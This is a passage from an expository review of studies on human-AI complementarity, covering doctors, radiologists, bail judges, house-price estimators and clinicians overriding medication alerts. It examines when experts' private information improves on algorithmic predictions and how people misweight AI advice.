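So the doctors almost certainly knew something that the nine facts leave out. It may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. But the test does not show how much this information matters. The information may have shown up in so few pairs partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone.

The result also assumes that the decision to admit does not affect the recorded outcome. Suppose two patients have the same moderate bleed. The one who is admitted receives urgent treatment, which is recorded as an adverse outcome, while the one sent home recovers and is recorded as having none. The doctors would then seem to have known which patient was at greater risk, even if they had chosen at random. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much smaller in these hospitals because a separate specialist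 usually decides on treatment and readmissions reveal many mistaken discharges, but neither fact removes it completely.

### What the algorithm's information includes

What a positive result means depends on what the analyst puts into X. If X contains all the algorithm's inputs, as in the bleeding study, the expert must be using information from outside them. Alur and colleagues note that X can also be just the algorithm's output, in which case the expert may only be making better use of the same inputs. Two patients can have the same score for different reasons, one because of very low haemoglobin and the other because of fainting and heart failure. A doctor who knows which is more dangerous can tell which patient is at greater risk using only the algorithm's inputs, and so could a better formula.

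Even a test on the full inputs shows only that the doctors used information missing from those inputs. The Glasgow-Blatchford score sorts haemoglobin into bands, so a doctor who reads the exact value counts as having extra information, even though the hospital's computer has that value too. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the inputs. Still, a patient's chart contains much more than nine facts and sometimes lists blood thinners. An algorithm that reads the whole chart might capture everything the doctors used.

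An analyst could add more of the chart to X, but exact matches would soon run out. With imperfect matches, the true odds that the two decisions fell one way round and not the other are no longer even, and the test may raise false alarms. If the analyst uses L pairs and K artificial records, and rejects the assumption whenever the chance of luck is below α, the probability of a false alarm is at most

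α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where ε is how far the odds for the worst-matched pair are from 50–50. With 100 pairs and an ε of just 0.001, the middle term is already 9.5%, more than the usual 5% allowed for α. Closer matches require many more cases. For nine inputs that vary continuously, the proof that the test stays valid lets the number of pairs only about double when the number of cases grows a thousandfold.

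### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the data on the bleeding patients to find out where the doctors' input helped. Sorting 2,893 of them by the nine facts produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients, too few to draw conclusions about any one group.

They therefore formed larger groups that are algorithmically indistinguishable. This means that the patients in a group may have different inputs, but no algorithm in a chosen class can make much use of those differences to predict who will come to harm. Formally, for every algorithm f in the class, the covariance between f(X) and Y within the group must be no larger than a small number α, in either direction. (This α is separate from the one in ExpertTest.)

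Since the algorithms have nothing more to offer within such a group, the analyst can predict from the human's decision instead. Compared with any algorithm in the class, this lowers the average squared error by at least

4 × Cov(Y, H)² − 2α.

Suppose half of a group of patients come to harm, and doctors admit 80% of those patients and 20% of the rest, which is half of the group overall. Without the doctors' decisions, the best forecast is a 50% risk for everyone, with a mean squared error of 0.25. With them, the best forecast is 80% for patients who were admitted and 20% for those sent home, and the error falls to 0.16. The covariance between admission and harm is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, which equals the reduction in error.

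For the bleeding patients, the chosen class was decision trees with at most three questions in a row, which produced seven groups. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the doctors' decisions still carried information within groups, most of all in one. But across all the patients, using those decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance.

Consulting the doctor only where it helps most looks more promising. One policy leaves decisions about a single group of patients to the doctor and automates the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients with adverse outcomes and reduced admissions among the other patients from 77% to 54%. Guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients with adverse outcomes, so a hospital could not simply adopt this policy. Alur and colleagues also compared 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients,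 so this one may do less well on new patients.

These groups depend on the class of algorithms. A doctor who adds something within them may have private information, or may be reasoning in a way that a three-question tree cannot. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better on average, but they correctly recognised as negative some of the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms answered yes. The radiologists had only the X-ray, so this came from their reasoning rather than from private information.

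The three radiologists' advantage in this group was also smaller than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. Answering yes every time would have been right 106 times, while the radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. They did better on the study's measure, a correlation, because anyone who always gives the same answer scores zero on it. The study took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer, and those five may share some of the same habits.

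In another task from the same paper, people did have information the algorithm lacked. They looked at photos of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The algorithm received only 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people in it. It was right 72% of the time, against 67% for the best set of human guessers, yet the human guesses still carried information about photos the algorithm could not tell apart. Whatever people noticed was in the photo, so a model that can process images could receive it as well.

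None of this measures the value of the human's contribution. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) do so in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* by imagining an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the information available. The value of the human's decisions is how much better this decision-maker does with both those decisions and the AI's predictions than with the predictions alone.

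The two imaginary experts both missed by 2 on average, but only the one who used U can improve the algorithm's predictions. Adding that expert's estimates to the algorithm lowers its squared error from 1 to 0, while adding those of the expert who ignored U leaves it at 1.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the correct answer. Radiologists' written reports added value to all five image models tested, and each model added value to the reports. In a study of people trying to spot deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available in the recorded information, and unaided human decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so they left much of the predictions' value unused. The measure gives the most that a perfect user could gain. Like a test that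 uses only the algorithm's output, it does not separate having extra facts from making better use of the same ones.

### When the decision hides the outcome

All these methods need an outcome for every case, but bail decisions often prevent one. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court can later see whether the defendant failed to appear or was arrested again. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can find out what would have happened after release, so an algorithm that would have released that person cannot be scored on the case.

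Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on facts such as age and criminal record. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. No one can observe how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, and assuming the best or the worst about all of them is almost useless here. Depending on the assumption, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

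The solution depends on the court assigning judges to cases almost at random. All the judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, and extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. At that point nobody is detained, so the line gives an estimated misconduct rate for all defendants, which was 14.7%. They repeated this for only the defendants below a given risk score, to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm released exactly that group. Releasing everyone it recommended for release, about 84.5% of defendants, would give a rate of 13.8%.

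They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants and 17% of those commit misconduct. The algorithm would release just as many people with a misconduct rate of 13.8%, so leniency cannot explain the gap. Even choosing at random would give the judge a lower misconduct rate, the overall rate of 14.7%.

By this standard, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 69% did worse than chance. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6 for the first. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Compared with a more sophisticated algorithm that used the same inputs, 95% of the judges did worse.

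The estimates depend on the accuracy of the extended line. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the extremes for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The judges might also have had another aim. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could care more about violence than missed court dates. Counting only violent offences, or weighting each offence by its cost to society, gave similar results.

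Court records may also fail to show what a judge knows. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, apparently because it changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge with a good reason to override the algorithm may therefore follow it anyway, and that reason will not appear in the data.

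### Whether the better bail judges knew more

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so luck alone does not explain the difference. But the estimates for individual judges are imprecise, and Angelova and colleagues classed as "high-skill" every judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, so some members of that group may well be worse. As a group, though, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

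The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar experience and politics. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear difference in background. Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and the two models would have led to almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, and the other judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from information the algorithm does not use.

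It is less clear that the better judges had more of this information. Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, from a written report with the same format for everyone. The report includes the algorithm's inputs, and also details of the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. The hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks the defendant nothing. The other judges therefore had access to most of what the better judges knew.

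The judges differed in how they used it. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although both are weak predictors of risk. They were also more willing to release people with an officer's warning or a charge of violence against an adult, which do predict misconduct. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

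These judges had information the algorithm lacked, which gave them a chance to outperform it. Only a minority used that information well enough to do so, and most made worse decisions than the algorithm did.

Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and much of the difference remains unexplained. Adding facts from the written reports to the models that imitated the judges explained little more of either group's performance. The better judges may have noticed details that the researchers did not code. They may also have changed what defendants did instead of predicting it better. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge could get better results by ordering it without being better at telling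 who is dangerous.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges use. Many of those facts are already in the written report, and an algorithm trained on outcomes could learn how much weight to give each one, which most of the judges had failed to do.

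## Experiments that vary what the human knows

Records of past decisions show only what experts did with the facts they happened to have. In an experiment, researchers can give people a fact in some cases, withhold it in others, and measure how much it improves their decisions.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose cases drawn from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The radiologists always had the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also had the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both, or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can answer questions that the X-ray alone cannot. For example, a cloudy patch on a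 lung is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. Before the radiologists began, Agarwal and colleagues told them this and showed them 50 examples of its output.

Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so each worked both with and without the AI and the history. Most, 159, read 60 different patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The last 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of a patient changes when the AI's prediction is added.

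For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability that a condition was present and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, clouding in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used expert consensus as the standard. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai assessed every patient from the X-ray and the history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%.

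The history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the expert standard by 4.0%. The gap was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement was about 0.01. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' probabilities on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since seeing them moved their own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's. The history did not clearly help more or less when radiologists also had the AI's predictions.

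The 4.0% improvement measures the value of private information unusually directly, because only the history changed. However, the five experts who set the standard had also read the history, so some of the improvement may be radiologists agreeing more with people who had read the same notes, rather than being right more often. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with other standards, including one based on the other participants' answers, but those standards are also based on opinion.

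The history was already on file and was private only because nobody had given it to CheXpert. Agarwal and colleagues explain that such records are hard to use for training because privacy rules require someone to review the text by hand.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI's prediction would be if it were optimally combined with the probability a radiologist gave after reading the history. They used a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than one without it. The AI alone scored 0.85 and the combination scored 0.88. The difference comes partly from the history and partly from the radiologists' own reading of the image, so it doesn't measure the effect of private information alone.

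### Two errors in combining opinions

Radiologists moved towards a more accurate AI without becoming more accurate on average, because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions improved their accuracy when it gave a finding a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure, and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

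Someone who combined evidence perfectly would not do worse on average for having more of it, because they could always ignore what was useless. To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to the repeated readings:

log-odds of final opinion = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of own opinion.

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Taking logarithms makes it possible to add separate pieces of evidence. For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what its prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows.

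The first error was to give the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. By itself, this error would waste some of the AI's information but do no harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the correct answer.

The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI puts it at 40%. Because 40% is higher than 20%, the AI's prediction looks like further evidence for the finding. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight would raise their estimate to 80%.

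But the AI's probability may be above 20% because of the same shadow, which the radiologist has already taken into account. Suppose that when a radiologist's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 40%, the finding is present half the time. The radiologist should then lower the estimate to 50%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist instead raises it to 65%. Giving the AI too little weight makes this mistake smaller, but the radiologist still moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

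The real radiologists did much the same. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they on average raised their own probability, although a perfect reasoner would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's opinion as independent.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in the gap from the expert standard when the AI was shown |
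|---|---|---|
| Moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |
| Moves in the right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves in the right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost zero.

The AI improved the accuracy of 48% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses showing that experience and unaided accuracy do not reliably predict who benefits, but that people who are better at judging their own accuracy benefit more. In related work on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) concluded that people underuse AI predictions mainly because they are overconfident in their own information, and less because they distrust the AI.

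Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI. For clouding in the lungs, the AI decides nearly every case under the best policy if a missed diagnosis costs society less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. In the fact-checking study, the best policy also automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. These people did see the AI's prediction, but it helped almost not at all.

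This arrangement uses what radiologists know, but it provides little oversight. A radiologist who never sees the AI's answer cannot correct it, and nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident.

### Missing facts and different mistakes

The radiology experiment varied what people knew but used the same AI throughout. Hemmer and colleagues ran two experiments on different sources of complementarity. In the first, people had a fact the AI lacked. In the second, people and the AI had the same image, but the AI varied in how well it compensated for people's mistakes.

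In the first experiment, an AI estimated house prices from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. For each of 15 houses, participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. Of the 101 people in the analysis, 48 also had a photo of each house.

| Average error | Without photo | With photo |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
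| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People using the AI did clearly better than the AI alone when they had the photo, but without it the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The photo reduced people's error by about $51,000 when they worked alone but by only about $12,000 when they used the AI, partly because the AI had already corrected many of the mistakes people made without a photo.

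Hemmer and colleagues also calculated that always choosing the better of the two estimates would reduce the AI's average error by $42,995 without the photo and $61,970 with it. So about two thirds of the possible improvement was available even when people had no more facts about the house than the AI did. Some of this was luck, since a poor guess will sometimes be closer than a good estimate. People achieved 34% of the possible improvement without the photo and 45% with it, but they lost much of this by making some of the AI's better estimates worse.

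In the second experiment, 144 people sorted distorted photos into 16 categories, such as dogs and airplanes. Everyone had the same images as the AI. Hemmer and colleagues trained two versions of the AI, one in the usual way and one to do well on images that people find difficult. They then chose 15 images, of which each version misclassified a different four.

People alone got about 30% of the images wrong, and each AI alone got 27% wrong. People's error rate fell to 25% with the ordinary AI and to 15% with the AI trained to complement them. The 15% result was a much larger proportional improvement on the AI alone than the improvement from the photo of the house, even though neither the people nor the AI had private information.

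The comparison does not show that different skills generally matter more than missing facts, because the tasks were different and Hemmer and colleagues chose images on which the AIs' mistakes did not overlap. People can also tell relatively easily when to trust themselves on an image task. Someone who clearly sees a dog has good reason to reject the answer "airplane", but someone valuing a house has no comparable way to tell which of two prices is closer. Still, the experiment shows that an overseer with no extra facts can correct many of an AI's mistakes if people rarely make those mistakes.

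### Knowing when a private fact matters

People may fail to use private information because they do not realise that the AI lacks it. Holstein and colleagues tested whether telling them would help. They asked 664 people to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, from eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model had only five of these facts, and lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish. Having all eight would have raised such a model's accuracy from 70% to 81%.

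One group of participants was not told what was missing. A second group was told once, at the start. For a third group, the display also highlighted the missing facts for every house. All three groups practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted prices for 12 more without feedback.

Experienced house-hunters who did not get the repeated reminders often set the model's prediction aside. One of them, who had received the notice at the start, wrote that the predictions were no help, especially as they were missing information. Experienced people who got the reminders more often started from the model's prediction and adjusted it for the missing facts.

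But the reminders did not make people significantly more accurate. Someone who knows that the model lacks a fact may still not know how much that fact affects the price. On average, participants' predictions were about $17,800 closer to the true price than the model's, and people who had no reminders also did better than the model. Among less experienced people, those who received only the notice at the start were less accurate than those who received nothing.

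Most participants had probably worked out during practice which facts mattered. In their written comments, 80% mentioned at least one of the missing facts, and only 4% mentioned the heating, which added little to what the model already had. Reminders might help more when people have hundreds of facts to look through, or when they rarely find out whether they were right. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew that CheXpert had only the X-ray, but still combined its predictions badly with their own information.

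A person may also have exactly the information the AI lacks but fail to adjust how much they trust the AI. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to use "naïve advice weighting", averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weight each time, whether or not they know anything useful about the case.

Suppose a model values each of the five houses on a street at $300,000. Four are worth that much, but the fifth has a flooded basement and is worth $200,000. A local agent knows about the basement and values that house correctly, but overvalues each of the others by $30,000.

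| Method | Error on an ordinary house | Error on the flooded house | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model's price | $0 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Use the agent's price | $30,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Always take the midpoint | $15,000 | $50,000 | $22,000 |
| Use the agent's price for the flooded house only | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Averaging the agent's price with the model's at any fixed weight does worse than using the model's price alone, even though the agent knows the one fact that would correct the model. The average gives the agent's price too much weight for ordinary houses and too little for the flooded one.

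*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it has not used, instead of asking for their own forecast. The agent would answer "nothing" for an ordinary house and "take off $100,000" for the flooded one, so their poor sense of ordinary prices would never affect the result. The paper proves that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error.

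### How shared facts can spoil private ones

Asking for an adjustment works if the person knows which facts the AI has already used. Otherwise they may count a fact twice, as the radiologists did with shadows on an X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how this double counting can cancel out the benefit of the person's private information.

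In their model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown number. Each averages a set of equally informative clues. Some clues belong to both sets, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. The person knows how reliable each average is but treats the two averages as independent.

Let p, h and a be the precision of what was known beforehand, of the person's clues and of the AI's clues. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it rises as an estimate becomes more reliable. If T = p + h + a, the average squared error of the person using the AI is

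1/T + 2λa/T².

The first term is what the error would be if the two sets of clues did not overlap. The second is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because the AI has less to add and partly because the person counts the shared clues twice.

Suppose the person has four clues, and what was known beforehand is worth another four. The AI has seven clues, two of which the person also has. Then someone gives the AI an eighth clue, one that only the person had until now. If four clues have a precision of 1, the formula gives these errors:

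| Average squared error | AI has 7 clues, 2 shared | AI has 8 clues, 3 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Person with AI, counting shared clues twice | 0.338 | 0.344 |
| Person with AI, allowing for the overlap | 0.329 | 0.324 |

The new clue makes the AI more accurate and the person using the AI slightly less accurate. Before the change, the person improved on the AI's estimate despite counting two clues twice. Afterwards, the person still has one clue that the AI lacks and could improve on the AI's estimate by allowing for the clues they share, but instead makes it worse.

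Amin and colleagues prove that when a person counts shared clues twice, an AI's help always makes them more accurate if they share less than half of the AI's clues. If they share more than half, help from a weak AI makes them less accurate. If any clues are shared, an AI that gathers enough clues will eventually do better alone than with this person.

They expect the overlap to stay about the same as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of data, because it will pick up shared and unshared clues in the same proportions. But the overlap can change if the pool grows. When a hospital connects a model to its doctors' notes, for example, the doctors already have many of the new clues. The doctors then have less information that the AI lacks, and they are more likely to mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

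This model covers only one error. It assumes that people know how reliable the AI is, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions much too little weight. It also leaves out that a person could ask the AI which facts it used and so avoid counting them twice. Amin and colleagues suggest designing displays that separate what is new in an AI's recommendation from what the person already knows, and training AI to predict what people miss.

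### Evidence that the AI is wrong

Oversight is most useful when the AI is wrong and the overseer has evidence of it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) created this situation in two experiments with physicians. An AI labelled fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, because the treatment worked equally well for everyone. The physicians treated the patients one after another and saw the results, so they gradually gathered the evidence they needed to reject the labels.

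The physicians started with no private information, only the ability to test the AI's claim, and they struggled to learn from the results even when a series of them was informative. In the first experiment the medicine was moderately effective, which makes the AI's error hard to notice from any single patient. A treatment that works about half the time will succeed for some patients labelled insensitive and fail for some labelled sensitive. To discover that the labels mean nothing, a physician has to compare success rates across the two groups.

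Someone who gives a wrong final answer after seeing an AI's recommendation may have ignored evidence, or they might have been wrong without the AI too. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment with heart sounds that can separate these possibilities. One group listened to each recording and classified it as normal or abnormal before receiving the AI's recommendation. They could replay the recording before giving a final answer. If someone's first answer was right and their final answer was wrong, they had been able to hear the correct answer but gave it up after seeing the recommendation.

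*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that lacks this kind of baseline but shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can affect radiologists. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Everyone had the image, so the more experienced radiologists did better because of their judgment, not because they had extra facts.

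People can also be wrong to reject an AI's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images before and after seeing an AI's answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its answer in 395 of these, and 96% of those diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Professors and senior residents were right in 25 of their 56 rejections, and junior residents in 8 of 48.

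Overall, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answers and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI therefore helped them a lot, but a clinician's decision to override it was weak evidence that it was wrong.

Experts sometimes keep their own wrong answer. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe. Without the AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases, and with it they did only slightly better. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and these errors persisted even when the AI indicated the correct diagnosis.

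In a survey by Hemmer and colleagues, most teams of people and AI did better than the human alone but not better than the AI alone. As support, they cite a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues had published by 2024. The cardiologists are a recent example of the same pattern. Like the reviews of clinicians and formulas, these comparisons of accuracy cannot show that people had nothing to add.

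## Why clinicians override medication alerts

Hospital software has logged millions of overrides of medication alerts, often with a reason the clinician chose from a menu. These were real decisions about the clinicians' own patients. The logs clearly show how often clinicians rejected the software's advice, but it is harder to establish why.

### What the software checks

Most medication alerts come from fixed rules that compare a new order with a few items in the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied such a system at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area. It checked each order against the patient's current drugs, using about 5,000 rules on harmful combinations. If a combination was life-threatening, the clinician had to stop one of the drugs. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the clinician could cancel the order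 or give a reason and go ahead. Milder warnings did not interrupt the clinician.

Allergy alert software compares each order with the patient's allergy list. At the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, the software checks for the listed drug, other drugs in its class, and a wider group of drugs that might cause the same reaction. For example, an order for codeine triggers an alert if the patient has a recorded reaction to morphine. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the list.

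A medication alert can follow its rule exactly and still give advice that the clinician should reject. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) assessed 307 overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. They found that 246 of the alerts had followed their rules and that physicians were right, given the patient, to override 244. Physicians were therefore right to override at least 183 alerts that had followed their rules.

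### When an override is right

Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Panels of physicians, pharmacists or nurses judged these overrides. They drew up criteria from guidelines and clinical experience, then read the charts to check whether the clinician's reason was justified. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, scoring 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the share of overrides they approved varied widely between studies.

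| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers approved, lowest and highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14% to 57% |

Even the ranking of alert types changes between hospitals. Allergy overrides have the highest approval rate in this table but had the lowest in the Saudi sample. Reviewers there approved 62% of the overrides of ordinary allergy alerts and 43% of those in a separate category for new allergies.

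Some of the variation probably comes from the alerts, since a hospital that warns about every conceivable interaction will have many overrides that are easy to justify. The criteria for judging overrides also matter. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, and their panel judged 158 of them (32%) inappropriate. The panel rejected these by drug pair, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply, and reviewed charts in detail only for the other 338. An override could therefore be judged inappropriate even if the clinician had a good reason specific to the patient.

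Reading every chart would not solve this problem, because a chart contains only what someone wrote down. If a doctor overrides an alert because of something the patient said, but doesn't record it, a reviewer may think the override was careless. Still, the overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate do seem to be more dangerous. In one intensive care study from the systematic review, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

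A high approval rate can also reflect the alerts more than the clinicians' judgment. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department, all of types that physicians there often overrode. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient. Physicians responded appropriately to 353 of the 382, but someone who overrode every alert unread would have been right about the 354 irrelevant ones. Physicians heeded 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. These judgments of appropriateness are also less reliable than those in the systematic review, because the reviewers' agreement about the physicians' responses was only 0.28 on the same scale.

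### Reasons on a menu

In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected about two million recorded override reasons from ten American sites. The table below lists the main categories and adds the source of correction each one suggests.

| Recorded reason | Share of reasons | Sites offering it | Source it suggests |
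|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | 5 | Ability to check |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | 9 | Better judgment, or a fact about the patient |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | 9 | Better judgment, or a different objective |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% | 5 | A fact the rule lacks or ignores |
| Dose adjusted | 5% | 3 | Agreement with the warning |
| Nothing to do with interactions | 4% | 7 | None |
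| Error in data | 0.1% | 2 | A wrong entry in the record |

Clinicians chose reasons involving missing facts for only about 6% of these overrides, but they could choose only from a menu, and half the sites did not offer earlier tolerance as an option. The menus ranged from 3 options to 100. Some sites used one list for every kind of alert, so a clinician could dismiss a warning about two interacting drugs with "Patient is NOT pregnant". At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians gave earlier tolerance as the reason for 26% of their overrides.

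Many clinicians give no reason for overriding an alert. In the full Saudi data, physicians overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of these overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates what happened, for another 43.4%. They typed a comment for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of the comments were nonsense such as "CCCC". Many of the overrides hardly needed explaining. For example, a physician who combined tablets of different strengths to reach a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs.

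Slight and colleagues compared the reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts with the patients' charts. Among the overrides their panel had accepted, clinicians promised to monitor the patient in 121 cases and did so in 43. In 78 cases clinicians said the patient had already tolerated the combination, and in 63 of these the claim was plausible because the newer drug had had time to build up in the body. Some of what clinicians knew also went unrecorded in the menu. In 80 cases the clinician chose "other" and typed nothing, but the notes suggested a possible reason in 70 of them, and in 47 the patient had taken both drugs before.

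The override reason a clinician picks from a menu is weak evidence of what they knew. They may have picked the top item to get past the alert. Even if the reason is true, it may not be why they overrode the alert.

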